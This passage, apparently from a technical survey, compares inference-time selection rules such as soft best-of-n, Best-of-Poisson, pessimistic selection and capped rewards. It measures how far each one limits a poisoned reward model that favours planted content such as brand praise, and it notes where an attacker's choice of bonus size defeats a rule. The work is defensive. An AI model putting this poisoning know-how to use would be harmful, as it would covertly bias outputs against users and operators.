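This rule dilutes a small bonus but not a large one. Suppose ordinary scores are standard normal, λ is 2, and one of 32 candidates is a target response of average quality with a bonus of 5. Its weight is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, while the weights of the other 31 sum to about 230 on average. The target is selected about 99% of the time. An attacker who can set the size of the bonus can therefore defeat the rule at any fixed λ above zero.

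An easy fix is to replace each score with its percentile among the policy's answers before applying the formula. The bonus can then at most move a target response to the top percentile. For large n, the amplification factor is at most λ/(1 − e^(−λ)), which is about 8 when λ is 8.

Khalaf and colleagues also propose *Best-of-Poisson*, which has one setting instead of two. For each prompt, the system draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds 1, and runs best-of-n with that many answers. This closely approximates the ideal policy under a KL penalty. If the scores are uniformly distributed, its KL divergence exceeds the ideal policy's by at most 0.007 nats at the same average score. However, it limits poisoning barely more than a fixed n does. In the worst case, the share of target responses is 1 − (1 − p)e^(−μp). With an average of 32 answers and p = 1%, this is 27.4%,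 compared with 27.5% for a fixed n of 32.

### Tuning against trusted labels

Both of these methods need someone to choose λ or μ. *HedgeTune*, from the same paper, chooses it with a set of answers that have a trusted quality rating as well as a score:

1. Convert each score to a percentile u between 0 and 1.
2. For any candidate setting, calculate how the average trusted rating of the output would change if the setting increased slightly.
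3. Search for the setting at which this change is zero.

For ordinary best-of-n, the condition in the third step is

∫₀¹ t(u) (1 + n log u) uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0,

where t(u) is the average trusted rating at percentile u. For soft best-of-n, the condition is that among the answers the rule selects, a higher percentile no longer goes with a higher rating. The search doesn't require access to the policy, only the two sets of numbers. It does assume that quality has a single peak, and quality can turn more than once.

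Khalaf and colleagues first tested the method on 60,000 answers to one prompt, reversing the relation between score and quality at the top of the range. When the reversal affected the top 5% of scores, tuned soft best-of-n gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50. They then trained small reward models on preferences from a larger one, in some cases with 25% label noise, and used them to choose among 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Where quality would have fallen at large n, tuning found the peak in quality. Where a reward model was wrong throughout, the best setting was λ = 0, which ignores its scores.

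Tuning n gives up little quality because it maximises quality, but it relies on raters' labels. If raters don't mind the praise in the earlier brand example, HedgeTune would recommend a large n. An operator could subtract points for the praise only after identifying it, and could then simply filter it out.

The same problem affects Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino's method, which uses trusted labels to weight several scorers. The method can give a negative weight to a scorer that is harmful overall, but a scorer that is accurate apart from a bias toward one brand would keep a high weight.

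In Khattar and colleagues' robot experiments, softer selection helped more in some conditions than in others. At n = 75, the best settings raised the share of tasks completed safely from 48.7% to 53.0% when the simulated arm responded too weakly and from 47.8% to 52.2% when it responded too strongly. With random errors in object positions, the gain was only about one percentage point. They call soft selection a modest mitigation. Reweighting the safety and progress scores with trusted data helped in one group of tasks but made results worse on both measures for the arm that responded too weakly.

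### Stopping early

Yano and colleagues' early-stopping rule needs no trusted labels. After each new answer, the system fits two overlapping normal distributions to the scores so far. It treats the group with the higher mean as the correct answers and the other as the incorrect ones. If the lower group has the larger spread, the system stops at the n* given by the formula described earlier and returns the best answer so far.

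Yano and colleagues found that stopping early improved accuracy and saved computation on problems where accuracy would otherwise have fallen. It did not improve accuracy on the other problems. They never stopped sampling before 32 answers, because the approximation is unreliable for small samples. With that minimum, the rule has no effect on a system that draws exactly 32 answers.

The rule assumes that the higher-scoring group is the correct one, but poisoning can also put the target responses in that group. Suppose ordinary scores are standard normal, and target responses have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The formula then gives an n* of about 66 million, so sampling continues to the end of the budget, with more chances to draw a target response. Yano and colleagues found such mix-ups rare with well-trained reward models and added a safeguard against them, but their reward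 models had no planted bonus. Rare targets cause a different problem. If target responses make up 1% of samples, a batch of 32 usually contains none, so the two fitted groups describe only ordinary answers.

### Pessimistic selection

Pessimistic methods trust a high score less when there is reason to think it could be wrong. The algorithm that Huang and colleagues propose, *InferenceTimePessimism*, gives each answer a weight of

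max(0, (r − c)/β),

where r is the score and β sets the degree of caution. The system draws n answers and chooses the baseline c so that their average weight is 1. It then goes through the answers and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and it returns the first one it accepts. If it accepts none, it returns one fresh draw.

The weight grows only in proportion to the score, so a bounded score limits amplification to roughly the maximum score divided by β, however large n becomes. For scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, a β of 1/32 gives a baseline of 0.75 and a cap of 8, the same cap as the top 4 of 32. About 1.4% of the time, none of the 32 draws is accepted. In their experiments, Huang and colleagues then returned the top-scoring answer. An operator worried about poisoning should not do this, because it restores the full effect of the bonus.

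The researchers compared the pessimistic rule with best-of-8,192 on a small model, Phi-3-Mini. On grade-school mathematics with the weakest of four reward models, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to single answers, while the pessimistic rule raised it by 0.9%. With the reward model that gave the largest gains on that task, best-of-n raised accuracy slightly more, by 13.1% against 12.4%. Many of the differences were within the margin of error. The researchers also used the best β for each case, which an operator could do only with trusted labels.

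*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) adjusts the level of caution for each prompt, using a formula that ranges from soft best-of-n to Huang and colleagues' rule. It estimates how crowded the top √n scores are near the maximum, and the more crowded they are, the more cautious the rule becomes. (Hsu and colleagues call this crowding a heavy tail, in a different sense from the Pareto tails discussed earlier.) In tests with up to 1,024 answers per prompt, their method reached higher peak quality than the fixed cautious rule and avoided the later decline in quality seen with best-of-n.

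The researchers report that the estimate is noisy for fewer than 50 answers. At n = 32, it would be based on five or six scores. A single planted score very close to the maximum would raise the estimate and make the rule more cautious, which is helpful, but an attacker could avoid this with a moderate bonus.

### Does a penalty on unfamiliar answers catch poison?

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, subtract a penalty from the score of each unusual answer. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features, using ordinary answers from the policy as training data. The network predicts well on familiar kinds of answer and badly on strange ones. The system then selects the answer with the highest value of

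r − λ × (prediction error).

With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on grade-school math, the reward model alone reached 79.3% accuracy at its best n but fell to 71.5% at n = 512. Adding the penalty raised accuracy at n = 512 to 81.1%. On a much harder set of reasoning tasks, the reward model alone ended at 1.7%, the reward model with the penalty at 11.0%, and the penalty alone at 22.1%. In one example, a long, wrong solution that the reward model had ranked first out of 1,000 dropped to 996th.

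Praise for a brand would probably escape the penalty. In Best-of-Venom, for example, the target responses were fluent rewrites of good answers. If a policy writes target responses 1% of the time, they also make up about 100 of every 10,000 examples used to train the small network. A policy trained on poisoned data would write them even more often. The penalty might still work if the poisoned scorer's internal features for target responses are unusual, because the small network has to predict those features, but Yu and colleagues did not test this.

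The penalty should work better against a rare word or a garbled string, but the model seldom samples these, which already limits the risk. A network that predicts too well also loses its value. In a comparison of designs, those with the lowest prediction error had lower final accuracy than simpler ones.

### Capped rewards

Capping the score removes the benefit of a very large bonus. In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) replace the score with B for answers above a threshold and zero for those below it. They set the threshold for each prompt to equal the average quality of the resulting output. Under a KL penalty with coefficient β, this raises the probability of an answer above the threshold, relative to one below it, by at most a factor of e^(B/β). With GPT-4 as the judge, their method won or tied over 66% of comparisons with other methods.

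Suppose scores are standard normal and B/β is 2. The threshold is then 0.79, about 22% of ordinary answers pass it, and a rare target becomes at most 3.1 times as common. The average output also scores 0.79. Plain best-of-3 protects slightly better against poisoning, since it makes a rare target at most 3 times as common, and its average output scores higher, at 0.85. With the capped reward, even a small bonus can have the full effect if it lifts an answer over the threshold.

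### Planted and natural errors

None of the papers behind these selection rules tested them on a poisoned scorer. The table gives each rule's ceiling for n = 32 and a 1% sampling rate, and the kind of error the rule was tested on.

| Rule | Ceiling | Errors in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Soft best-of-n on raw scores | 27.5% | Reversed top scores, label noise, simulator faults |
| Best-of-Poisson, 32 draws on average | 27.4% | Reversed top scores, label noise |
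| Early stopping, never before 32 | 27.5% | Natural errors |
| Penalty on unfamiliar answers | 27.5% if the target looks familiar | Natural errors |
| InferenceTimePessimism, cap of 8 | 8% | Natural errors |
| Best-of-Tails | Varies with the settings | Natural errors |

Researchers introduced the reversed scores, the label noise and the simulator faults deliberately, but none of these errors favoured a chosen kind of content. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino likewise used an artificial reward that favoured wrong answers at a set rate. The direct evidence for defences against planted errors comes from Tong and colleagues' tests on poisoned judges and, to a lesser extent, from Baumgärtner and colleagues' test of a clean scorer on the same candidates. The n/k cap follows from counting and holds for any scores, so it doesn't depend on such a test.

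### A choice for a system with n = 32

A service might draw 32 answers to each request and rank them with a downloaded reward model. When users ask for product recommendations, 1% of the policy's answers praise one brand, and the operator wants such praise in no more than 5% of outputs. If the reward model is poisoned to favor that brand, plain best-of-n could return the praise 27.5% of the time.

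To guarantee a limit of L with a random pick, the operator needs a k of at least np/L. Here np/L is 0.32/0.05 = 6.4, so the smallest k that works is 7, which caps the share at 4.6%. If scores are normally distributed, the output's average score falls from 2.07 to 1.31 standard deviations above that of a single draw.

If the operator has a second scorer from a separate source, the system can discard the 16 candidates that scorer ranks lowest, then pick at random from the first scorer's top 4 among the rest. The cap is 4% if the second scorer is neutral about the brand, 0.8% if it removes 90% of the brand praise, and 8% if it is also poisoned. The first scorer's average score for the output is between 1.20, if the two scorers are unrelated, and 1.58, if they agree completely. This is the better choice for the recommendation prompts if the operator can accept 8% in the worst case. Otherwise,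 k = 7 without the second scorer is safer.

The same service may also answer mathematics questions, where correct solutions can be rare and brand praise is even rarer. If 0.01% of sampled answers contain the praise, plain best-of-32 returns it at most about 0.3% of the time, so the operator can keep k = 1 for these questions and lose no correct answers to the random pick. The rates need checking, since 300 draws without a target response show only that the rate is probably below 1%. The operator can estimate them from the stored answers from the rescoring test, and can try each rule on the same pool before users see any change.
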